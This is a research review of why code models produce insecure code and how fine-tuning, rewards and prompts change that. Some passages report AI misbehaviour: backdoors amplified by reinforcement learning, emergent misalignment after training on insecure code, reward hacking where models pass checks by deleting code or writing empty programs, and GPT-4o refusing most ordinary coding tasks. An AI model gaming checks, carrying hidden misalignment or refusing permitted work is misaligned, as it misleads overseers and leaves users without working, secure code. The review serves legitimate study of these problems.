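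A matching error is stronger evidence of copying when the model would be unlikely to make it otherwise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has memorised a faulty line, and that it always repeats the line if it has. If a model that hadn't memorised the line would make the same mistake 30% of the time, a match raises the probability of memorisation from 10% to only 27%. If it would make the mistake once in 1,000 times, a match raises the probability to 99%. This is why a missing check is usually weak evidence of copying, while an arbitrary wrong number or a matching spelling mistake is much stronger evidence.

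Checking whether a bug was in the training data can help rule out verbatim copying, as it did for the many simple bugs (SStuBs) that models reproduced although neither the buggy nor the fixed version was in that data. But it can't rule out that a model learned the same faulty pattern from other code. To test for that, researchers have to change the training data, as in the experiment where removing flagged functions made a model's output less faulty. Flaws that remain after thorough cleaning are more likely to come from the model itself.

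Researchers could run another test with a new programming language, which would have no public code to learn from. They could give people and models the same manual and tasks. If both made the same mistakes, neither could have copied them from existing programs in that language. Both could still have carried over habits from older languages, so the tasks would also have to include features that no older language has.

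## Fine-tuning towards secure code and towards insecure code

Researchers have used fine-tuning both to reduce and to increase how often code models write insecure code. These experiments help show whether a model that writes insecure code is unable to write the secure version or just less likely to.

### Learning from the tokens that changed

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, an early method. They started from three public datasets of security fixes. Many of the supposed fixes did something else, such as changing a directory name, so He and Vechev checked them by hand and kept 803 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The pairs cover nine types of weakness in Python, C and C++.

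Next, they marked the tokens that differ within each pair. In one pair, a Python function puts a user's text into a web page, and the fix wraps that text in a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any script in it harmless. The rest of the function is the same in both versions and doesn't affect security, so SVEN learns about security only from the changed tokens.

SVEN leaves the model's own parameters alone and adds two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A prefix is a set of learned numbers that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. It is about 0.1% of the size of the model. The training loss has three parts:

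1. On the changed tokens, the loss is −ln P, where P is the token's probability with the matching prefix. This makes the fix more likely with the secure prefix and the flaw more likely with the vulnerable one.
2. Also on the changed tokens, the loss includes −ln(P/(P + P′)), where P′ is the token's probability with the other prefix. If `escape` has a probability of 60% with the secure prefix and 30% with the vulnerable one, this part is 0.41. If the 30% falls to 5%, it drops to 0.08.
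3. On the unchanged tokens, a penalty keeps the probabilities close to those of the original model, so that it can still write working code.

He and Vechev tested the method mainly on scenarios adapted from Pearce's Copilot study, using CodeQL to check whether the generated programs were secure. Of the programs generated by the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, 59.1% were secure without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix, and 36.8% with the vulnerable prefix. The secure prefix lowered the model's success rate on HumanEval from 14.0% to 11.7%.

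CodeGen could probably already write both secure and insecure code, and the prefix changed which one it tended to write. 803 pairs and such a small prefix are unlikely to have taught it nine areas of security from nothing. Data quality mattered more than quantity, since training on 19 times as many unchecked pairs gave worse results for both security and functional correctness.

The effect of temperature fits this explanation. The share of CodeGen's programs that were secure hardly changed with temperature, as one would expect if a low temperature removes some flaws and makes others more common. With the secure prefix, lower temperatures clearly increased this share, presumably because the secure version of the code had become more likely in most places.

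SVEN also helped with some weaknesses that were absent from its training data. The secure share rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four such types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of 13. In one scenario about file permissions, the share fell by 20 points.

SafeCoder, the successor to SVEN, combines security training with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched 145 million changes on GitHub and used CodeQL to confirm which ones removed a vulnerability. Only 465 examples remained after cleaning, and they added SVEN's data to these. One example replaces a 1024-bit RSA key with a 2048-bit key. Chen and colleagues found that Codex also tended to use RSA keys that were too short.

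In tests on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, ordinary instruction tuning raised the share of secure programs by only 3 to 10 percentage points, to between 59% and 70%. Adding SafeCoder raised it to between 89% and 93%, while HumanEval scores were 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary tuning alone.

SafeCoder had little effect on weaknesses absent from its training data. Of the four models tested on them, one improved by 10 points, two barely changed and one got 4 points worse. This suggests that SafeCoder mostly corrected particular insecure coding patterns and did not make the models' code more secure in general.

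### Secure code that doesn't work

Both studies measured security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another. A model could therefore do well on both sets without writing code that was secure and also worked.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports an extreme example. On one prompt about cross-site scripting, all of SVEN's programs were secure, compared with 22.8% of CodeGen's, but only 4% were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of CodeGen's. On 11 of 33 prompts, SVEN's code was at least as secure as the original model's but less often both secure and correct.

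In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found that SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't change the model's parameters often improved security by deleting the vulnerable lines or writing code unrelated to the task. One program contained only the imports and the first line of the function. CodeQL reports no vulnerabilities in such a program, and it also missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in the code that the researchers tested.

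*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) compared success rates under CodeQL alone with success rates when programs had to pass both their functional tests and a combination of scanners. The rate fell from 54.6% to 10.2% for SafeCoder and from 66.3% to 7.0% for SVEN. These drops show how misleading a scanner can be, but not whether the methods made the original models better or worse.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

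Real security fixes are scarce, and SafeCoder had only 465 examples. For *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) generated examples instead. They had a language model write programming tasks likely to lead to particular weaknesses, then collected vulnerable answers from the model they wanted to improve. They told that model what was wrong, had it repair its own code, and trained it to prefer the repaired version.

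On a Meta benchmark that uses a scanner, ProSec lowered the share of vulnerable code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Scores on ordinary programming tasks rose slightly. The models could repair these flaws when told about them, which is further evidence that they often already had the ability to write secure code.

Xu and colleagues also trained on normal answers to normal tasks, so that the model wouldn't add security checks everywhere. When they used only a tenth of this extra data, the vulnerable share fell to 5.9%, the lowest of any version, but the score for working code fell from 42.8% before any security training to 15.3%.

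### What passing tests leaves uncorrected

Reinforcement learning on tests avoids that problem, because a program that does nothing fails them. It can also correct common mistakes that the tests catch, but vulnerabilities that the tests miss don't affect the reward.

The formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning shows what happens to such vulnerabilities. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are secure and work, 20% work but are insecure, and 60% are broken but have no security flaws. The table compares three rewards at the same training strength as the earlier reinforcement learning example (β = 0.25). The numbers are percentages of all programs.

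| | Before training | Reward for passing tests | Average of test and security scores | Reward only for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 20 | 49 | 65 | 93 |
| Working but insecure | 20 | 49 | 9 | 2 |
| Broken but free of flaws | 60 | 3 | 26 | 5 |

Rewarding a model for passing tests more than doubles how often it writes programs that are both secure and working, but half of the working programs are still insecure. More training on the same tests would not change that proportion, so a user who accepts any working program would get insecure code as often as before.

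Training could make a model's code more or less secure. A missing check for an empty value can crash a program during a test, so training may correct that vulnerability by accident. But an added security check can break a feature, and training would then push the model to leave the check out.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a control in which a model's rate of insecure code stayed at 2% during reinforcement learning on correct answers. The rate rose only when earlier fine-tuning on poisoned examples had linked insecure code to a way of getting correct answers. An unrewarded flaw can therefore spread if it occurs together with rewarded behavior.

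In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with two rewards, one for security and one for keeping its answers similar in length and structure to its original ones. Without the security reward, 48.1% of its answers to security tasks were secure, almost the same as the 47.6% before training, while its score for working code rose by about 2 points. This fits the calculation, although similarity to an earlier answer is only a rough substitute for tests.

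Current models still write working code much more often than secure code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the SusVibes tasks with a coding tool called OpenCode. It met the functional requirements on 93% of the tasks and the security requirements on 28%. One would expect this gap after heavy training on functional tests, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to establish the cause.

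Tests miss ordinary bugs too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to fine-tune a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the task description covered. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training on incomplete tests makes this worse. The amount of reward going to wrong solutions stayed flat and the model still improved, so at least in that experiment, it didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

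### Adding security to the reward

Training can also reward security, but rewarding security alone again produces useless code. In early experiments by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*), a model rewarded this way learned to write empty programs or only comments. The researchers then averaged the security score with the share of functional tests passed. As the calculation above shows, a program that fails every test but has no security flaws can still earn half the reward under such an average.

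Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *PurpCode*. Their method first fine-tunes a model on examples that reason through relevant security rules, then uses reinforcement learning on programming and security tasks. On security tasks, the reward is 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the model has less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. To discourage needless refusals, Liu and colleagues included harmless questions and ordinary programming tasks that the model had to answer.

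They compared methods on the same Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The figures are percentages:

| | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure answers, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Secure answers, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Secure and working, CWEval in Python | 48 | 20 | 56 | 52 |
| Working code, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
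| Harmless requests answered, PHTest | 90.6 | 15.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 |

PurpCode gained 59 points on CodeLMSec, which checks only security, but just 4 points on CWEval, which also requires working code. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4, which suggests a set of 25 tasks, so the 4-point gain probably comes from a single task. PurpCode also made code in languages such as C++, Java and Rust more secure, although its security training focused on Python. The training can therefore carry over between languages, but this result doesn't show whether it carries over to new types of weakness.

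SafeCoder's high security score came largely from refusing to answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because He et al. designed SafeCoder to be part of a model's first instruction tuning and warned that it doesn't cover models that have already been instruction-tuned, as this Qwen model had been.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. Wu and colleagues found that ProSec lowered a combined score for security and working code in all three models they tested, from 32.5% to 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Their own method raised that score to 35.8%. In Liu's comparison, ProSec did slightly better than the original model.

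Le and colleagues tried a more reliable security signal, called FALCON. It runs attacks on the model's code, records what happens, and applies fixed rules to the record, such as checking whether the program read a file outside the permitted folder. On attacks from CWEval, the rules caught 97% of the insecure cases, while CodeQL caught 34%.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, giving equal weight to functional tests and security. The table shows the secure-and-working rate on separate tests, in percent, for different security rewards:

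| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's scanner | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| A model that scores security | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| Scanner and scoring model | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and scanner | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and scoring model | 52.0 | 77.3 |

All the models earned more reward as training went on. But when the smaller model trained with the scanner or the scoring model alone, its secure-and-working rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Attacks reduce the risk that a model learns to satisfy the check at the expense of the task, but they don't remove it. Le and colleagues reused attacks they had prepared before training, and a model could learn to resist only those.

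### Do larger models gain more?

Model size made little difference to the results of SVEN and SafeCoder. SVEN raised the share of secure code above 85% for all three sizes of CodeGen and did best with the middle one. SafeCoder raised the share to 92.1% for the 1-billion-parameter StarCoder and 93.0% for the 3-billion version. Its gain over ordinary instruction tuning was slightly larger for the smaller model, at 29 percentage points compared with 25.

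The two Qwen2.5-Coder models in Wu's study also had similar gains in combined score, 3.5 points for the model with 3 billion parameters and 3.4 points for the one with 7 billion. Before the security training, about 47.6% of each model's answers were secure, although the larger model's code worked better.

A very small model may gain less from reinforcement learning because it seldom produces a good answer to reward. Yao and colleagues found that their method worked better than training on secure solutions at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but slightly worse on one benchmark at half a billion. In Le's experiment, the 7-billion model was far ahead after training with every reward, but part of its lead probably comes from being better at programming before the training.

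All these models are small by current standards. The results don't show how much security training would help the largest models of 2026, which may already have had similar training.

### What insecure code implies about its author

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o in the opposite direction, on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained vulnerabilities and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on similar requests that weren't in its training data. A short round of training was enough to make insecure code its normal answer, as SVEN's small prefix had done for secure code.

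The model also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that these effects were strongest in GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

To find out why, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not show the wider change, and neither did models trained on secure code.

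The flaws were the same in both versions, so they alone can't explain the difference. The versions differed in what an answer implied about its author. Putting a security hole into another person's program without a warning is careless or malicious, but supplying the same code for a class is helpful. The training seems to have taught the model about the kind of author behind the answers as well as about the code. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar inference to explain why buggy examples in a prompt made Codex write worse code, but in Betley's experiment the effect lasted after training and extended far beyond programming.

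Bugs in public code are mostly honest mistakes surrounded by code that works, whereas every answer in Betley's main dataset contained a vulnerability that the user had not asked for. The experiment therefore doesn't imply that ordinary training on GitHub makes models malicious. But it suggests that the effect of a faulty example depends partly on its context, so a model could learn different things from two datasets with the same number of bugs.

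## Asking for secure code, and asking the model to check its work

Most programmers can't fine-tune the models they use, but they can ask for secure code, warn about a particular flaw, or have the model review its own work. The results also help explain why a flaw appears. If a general reminder to write secure code removes a flaw, the model was already able to avoid it, because the reminder doesn't name the flaw. Success is harder to interpret when the prompt does name the flaw, because the prompt may have supplied knowledge the model lacked.

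### One extra sentence

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, researchers reran four current models on all 450 tasks with one more sentence in the request. It asked for code that met the requirements and was also secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". These are the percentages of tasks that passed:

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, reminder | Secure and working, no reminder | Secure and working, reminder |
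|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 91.8 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

For three of the four models, the gains are far too large to be due to chance. They can't come from empty or broken programs either, because the tests ran the code and about as many programs worked as before. Without the reminder, these models wrote far fewer secure programs than they could have.

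Even so, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure. The researchers, some of whom work on Qwen, conclude that models still lack some knowledge of secure coding. That may be true of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which hardly improved, but for the other three models the results also depended on the type of flaw. With the reminder, they wrote secure and working code for about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and deserialization (rebuilding objects from stored data). They almost never did so where the program had to withhold certain data or refuse to fetch certain addresses, and a request for security doesn't specify which ones.

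Earlier results were mixed. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes that on BaxBench a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others, and that another study of five models found no significant drop in the number of vulnerabilities. Reminders can also make code less likely to work. In *SecPI* (2026), security instructions lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on ordinary programming problems by 4.1% and 6.2%. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports no significant change in correctness for any of seven models, though all seven wrote longer programs.

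More detailed instructions don't necessarily work better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* describes a test on 28 BaxBench tasks in which a model received written security requirements. With the requirements, 86% of its working applications withstood every attack, compared with 65% without them. But the number of applications that were both secure and working rose only from 17 to 18. These figures imply that the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so most of the apparent improvement came from this drop.

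### Hints that the model writes for itself

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, compared general and specific hints on eight models. The Python tasks came from the benchmarks SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks), SecurityEval (121) and CyberSecEval (321). Each task targets one weakness, and CodeQL checked whether the model's program contained it.

In the first experiment, the model listed five vulnerabilities the task might lead to, then wrote the code with that list in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of programs with the target weakness, without and then with the list.

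| Model | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 9.8 → 9.8 | 19.0 → 22.3 | 12.8 → 10.3 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 6.0 → 6.8 | 9.9 → 12.4 | 17.8 → 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.8 → 9.6 | 23.1 → 20.7 | 16.2 → 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.2 → 6.6 | 24.0 → 15.7 | 17.1 → 16.2 |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 4.0 → 3.6 | 24.0 → 24.0 | 22.7 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 4.2 → 3.9 | 27.3 → 25.6 | 18.4 → 19.0 |
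| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.7 → 2.4 | 12.4 → 22.3 | 19.0 → 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 → 2.6 | 25.6 → 13.2 | 17.1 → 8.7 |

GPT-4o's rate fell by about half on two benchmarks and by more than 80% on the third. GPT-4o wrote the hints itself, so they added no outside knowledge. The other models improved much less, and GPT-3.5-turbo did far worse on SecurityEval with its own hints than without them.

Even a list that missed the target weakness helped GPT-4o on SecCodePLT, cutting its rate on such tasks from 17.6% to 8.2%. Such a list works much like a general reminder, although it may include a closely related weakness. When the list named and correctly described the target, the rate fell from 13.9% to zero. On the other two benchmarks, lists that missed the target had little effect on GPT-4o.

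Yan and colleagues conclude that a hint has to be precise as well as relevant. Their evidence from CyberSecEval is weaker than it looks. They report that precise hints lowered the rate by an average of 8.6 points across the eight models, but most of that average comes from Llama 3.2, whose rate fell from 75% to 25% on only four tasks. Without Llama 3.2, the average fall is 2.7 points.

### Naming the flaw, and repairing it afterwards

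Next, the researchers named the target weakness in the prompt. One version gave only its official name, while the other also explained how the weakness could arise in the task and how to avoid it. In separate repair experiments, the model first wrote code without hints, then received CodeQL's findings and had to fix the code. Some versions added an explanation of the findings, written by either GPT-4o or the model itself.

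This table gives the change in the share of programs with the target weakness, in percentage points. Each cell shows GPT-4o first, then the average of the other seven models.

| What the model received | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five hints | −12.4 / −1.4 | −12.4 / +0.5 | −8.4 / −0.7 |
| Name of the weakness | −13.8 / −2.3 | −15.7 / −3.8 | −7.8 / −0.7 |
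| Name and explanation | −13.9 / −3.0 | −17.3 / −5.6 | −9.3 / 0.0 |
| CodeQL's findings on its code | −5.3 / −1.1 | −14.3 / −3.3 | −9.0 / −5.0 |
| Findings explained by GPT-4o | −7.3 / −2.2 | −15.7 / −4.4 | −8.7 / −3.5 |
| Findings explained by the model | −7.3 / −0.8 | −15.7 / −0.1 | −8.4 / −4.4 |

GPT-4o got most of the benefit from its own hints, so it evidently had much of the knowledge it needed. On SecurityEval, the weaker models improved only when somebody else identified the weakness. They may have lacked the knowledge, or had it but failed to pick out the one risk that mattered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because a model's own list contained five weaknesses and the supplied hint contained only one.

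One program unpacked an archive without checking where its files would end up, so an attacker could overwrite files elsewhere. Given CodeQL's message, the model tidied the file names, which didn't stop the attack. Given an explanation, it checked that every file stayed inside the intended folder. But on CyberSecEval, the weaker models did better with the short message than with GPT-4o's longer explanation. Yan and colleagues suspect that these models followed only part of the advice.

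The benefit of specific feedback also appears in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where 64% of programs were secure when the model's critique of its own code was specific and 56% when it was general. This is only a correlation, and specific critiques may be easier to write for easier tasks.

Some of Yan and colleagues' repair figures contradict each other. They report that 9.7% of GPT-4o's SecCodePLT programs had the target weakness after repair with CodeQL's findings, but only 6.8% had any weakness at all, which is impossible. CodeQL both supplied the feedback and graded the result, and nobody tested whether the programs worked.

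### A newer model with worse defaults

Without hints, GPT-4o wrote code with the target weakness about twice as often as the older GPT-3.5-turbo on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval, and slightly less often on CyberSecEval. When each model used its own hints, GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on SecurityEval and CyberSecEval, and about equally well on SecCodePLT. The newer model was better able to avoid these flaws, but by default it did so less often on two of the three benchmarks.

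Size had no consistent effect. CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters was safer than the 7-billion version on two benchmarks, but on CyberSecEval 17.8% of its programs contained the target weakness, compared with 12.8% for the smaller model. The smaller model's rate may be lower because scanners find fewer flaws in incomplete or broken code.

Yan and colleagues caution against concluding that newer models are less secure because they are newer. They tested only eight models, and training data and instruction tuning also changed between generations. When they compare Llama 3 with CodeLlama, for example, they are also comparing general models with ones specialised for code.

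### Fewer severe warnings

In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) looked at how serious the flaws were as well as how many programs had them. They gave 424 security-sensitive Python tasks to GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The simplest of the five prompts asked for complete and correct code. The second added rules on format and quality, the third told the model to follow named security standards, the fourth asked for secure code without naming standards, and the fifth added that attackers might use the program. They checked the results with CodeQL and another scanner, Bandit.

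With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o produced no usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks, mostly because it refused. The second prompt added rules on format, which cut that number to 44. The table compares the second prompt with the one that mentioned attackers.

| | GPT-4o, format rules | GPT-4o, attackers mentioned | Llama, format rules | Llama, attackers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a warning | 76.3% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
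| High-severity share of Bandit's warnings | 20.8% | 13.6% | 21.2% | 24.4% |

Urmi and colleagues conclude that security prompts mainly shift risk from one level to another. For GPT-4o, low-severity warnings rose from 32.0% to 43.5% of all warnings, but these percentages fit a real reduction in warnings just as well as a shift, because the total may also have changed. Suppose GPT-4o's programs had 100 warnings at first, 32 of them low-severity. If the security prompt removed 26 of the more serious warnings and added none, the same 32 would make up 43% of the remaining 74.

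Some of the remaining warnings may also be harmless. GPT-4o often replaced `os.system`, which passes a command to the system's shell, with the safer `subprocess`. Bandit gives a low-severity warning whenever a program imports `subprocess`, so it can flag the repaired code too.

Counting flawed programs without counting refusals would be even more misleading. The number of Llama's programs that Bandit flagged fell 37%, from 279 after the second prompt to 176 after the last, mostly because Llama wrote 99 fewer usable programs.

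### Recognising a flaw and writing it anyway

Kabanov found that models could usually name the defence they had left out. Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested something closer to ordinary code review in *Broken by Default*. They gave five models 50 programming requests each and used their company's tool, COBALT, to look for vulnerabilities. For 90 of the 250 programs, a solver produced specific numbers that would trigger a vulnerability. The researchers then asked each model to review its own faulty programs, leaving out one because of a technical failure.

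The models identified 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable, a detection rate of 79%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18. Telling the models to write secure code had reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

Blain and Noiseux could not measure a false-alarm rate because they never showed the models secure code. A model that calls every program vulnerable would score 100% on their test. Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable and a model detects 79% of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the secure programs, 84% of its warnings are correct, but if it wrongly flags half of them, only 51% are.

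Many of the flaws involved reserving memory. C code usually calculates how much to reserve by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the computer stores that product as a 32-bit number, a request for 1,073,741,825 four-byte items wraps around to just 4 bytes, and the program then writes far past the end of the memory it reserved. Blain and Noiseux suspect that models omit a check for this overflow because most C code online omits it. But their proofs assume 32-bit arithmetic, and the same request wouldn't wrap around on an ordinary 64-bit computer.

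Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, show how an instruction to review code changes a model's probabilities. In their example, a program passes a user's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. They had a second model reproduce the program token by token, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. Right after `eval`, the style reviewer gave the original code a probability of 51%. The security reviewer gave it less than 1% and gave 74% to the start of a safer version.

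This comparison can help choose between several candidate programs. Where a task had both secure and insecure candidates, choosing this way gave a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. But often there was no secure candidate. In 86% of cases where a model wrote working but insecure code, all its other working attempts at that task were insecure too. Repeating the same prompt therefore rarely produces a secure version, though changing the prompt can.

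Reasoning before writing code doesn't reliably make the code secure either. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that show their full reasoning. Among the working programs whose reasoning mentioned security, 5% to 61% were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. In one task, a version of Qwen3.6 had to add a user's text to the front of a trusted web address. The model correctly identified "#" and "?" as dangerous characters in its reasoning, but its code didn't check for them, so an attacker could enter "evil.com#" and send the request to another site.

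Han and colleagues built a scanner that interrupts the model's reasoning as soon as it finds a flaw in the draft, then warns the model about the weakness and suggests a fix. On tasks where two of the models had previously written vulnerable code, the share of answers that were both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The warning may have supplied knowledge the model lacked in some cases, but the Qwen example shows that a model can generate the relevant fact and still leave it out of the code.

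### Finding flaws in other people's code

The contrast is even larger when models search existing software. Livshits (2026) notes in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that generated code has flaws, while AI tools are getting better at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities, even in programs that people had already tested heavily.

However, a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still write insecure programs. A search succeeds if any one of many attempts finds a flaw, and the searcher can often confirm the flaw by running an attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 100 independent attempts will find it more than 99% of the time. But writing a secure program requires getting every part right. If each of 100 functions independently has a 99% chance of being secure, all of them will be secure only 37% of the time.

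Livshits uses the same asymmetry to argue against relying on AI reviewers. Serious flaws often depend on rare combinations of conditions, so a reviewer may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger model or more time could find. Livshits prefers strict rules that prevent certain flaws while the model is writing, though these rules cover only the dangers someone has thought to specify.

### An unclear request or an imitated mistake?

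Leaving out a safeguard may not be a mistake if nobody asked for one. A function that fetches any web address is dangerous on a public server but reasonable in a private script, and extra checks can reject input that the user wanted to allow. On this view, a reminder to write secure code makes the request clearer, and the better code that follows isn't evidence that the model had been imitating bad programmers.

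In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, models almost never made programs secure when doing so depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which data. Rahman and colleagues found that automated reviewers also did badly when the security tests enforced requirements missing from the prompt. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether working code was secure, while the model that wrote the code explained 6%.

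Security instructions can also conflict with the request. Urmi and colleagues hand-checked 15 tasks, some of which explicitly called for an unsafe function such as `eval`. GPT-4o removed or altered something the user requested in 3 of the 15 under the format rules and in 9 or 10 under the security prompts. These changes improve scanner results, but a user with a good reason for the request might not want them.

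Unclear requests are a weaker explanation for insecure code when the safe version works just as well for the user. One task in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* asked for a Java program that reads uploaded YAML files. Kimi K3 used the default loader, which lets an uploaded file create objects of the attacker's choosing. Its program passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Given the same description, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader, and their programs passed every test. The description allowed either loader, so it doesn't explain why Kimi K3 used the dangerous one, but patterns learned from the training data could.

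There is also some direct evidence of copying. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six models in that benchmark and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 had the most word-for-word copies. The agents had no network access, so they couldn't have looked the code up. The description may have left room for a flaw, but in these cases the model reproduced one that a person had made.

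Stating the missing requirement and checking whether the flaw remains is one way to separate the two explanations. Urmi and colleagues ran a similar test by telling the models that attackers might use the program. Adding this to an otherwise identical prompt lowered the share of programs with a warning from 72.8% to 65.0% for Llama, but only from 72.5% to 72.0% for GPT-4o. Since some of their tasks required unsafe code, a better test would use ordinary requests and state the policy, for instance by listing the addresses that a program may fetch. If the model still let the program fetch any address, an unclear request could not explain the flaw.
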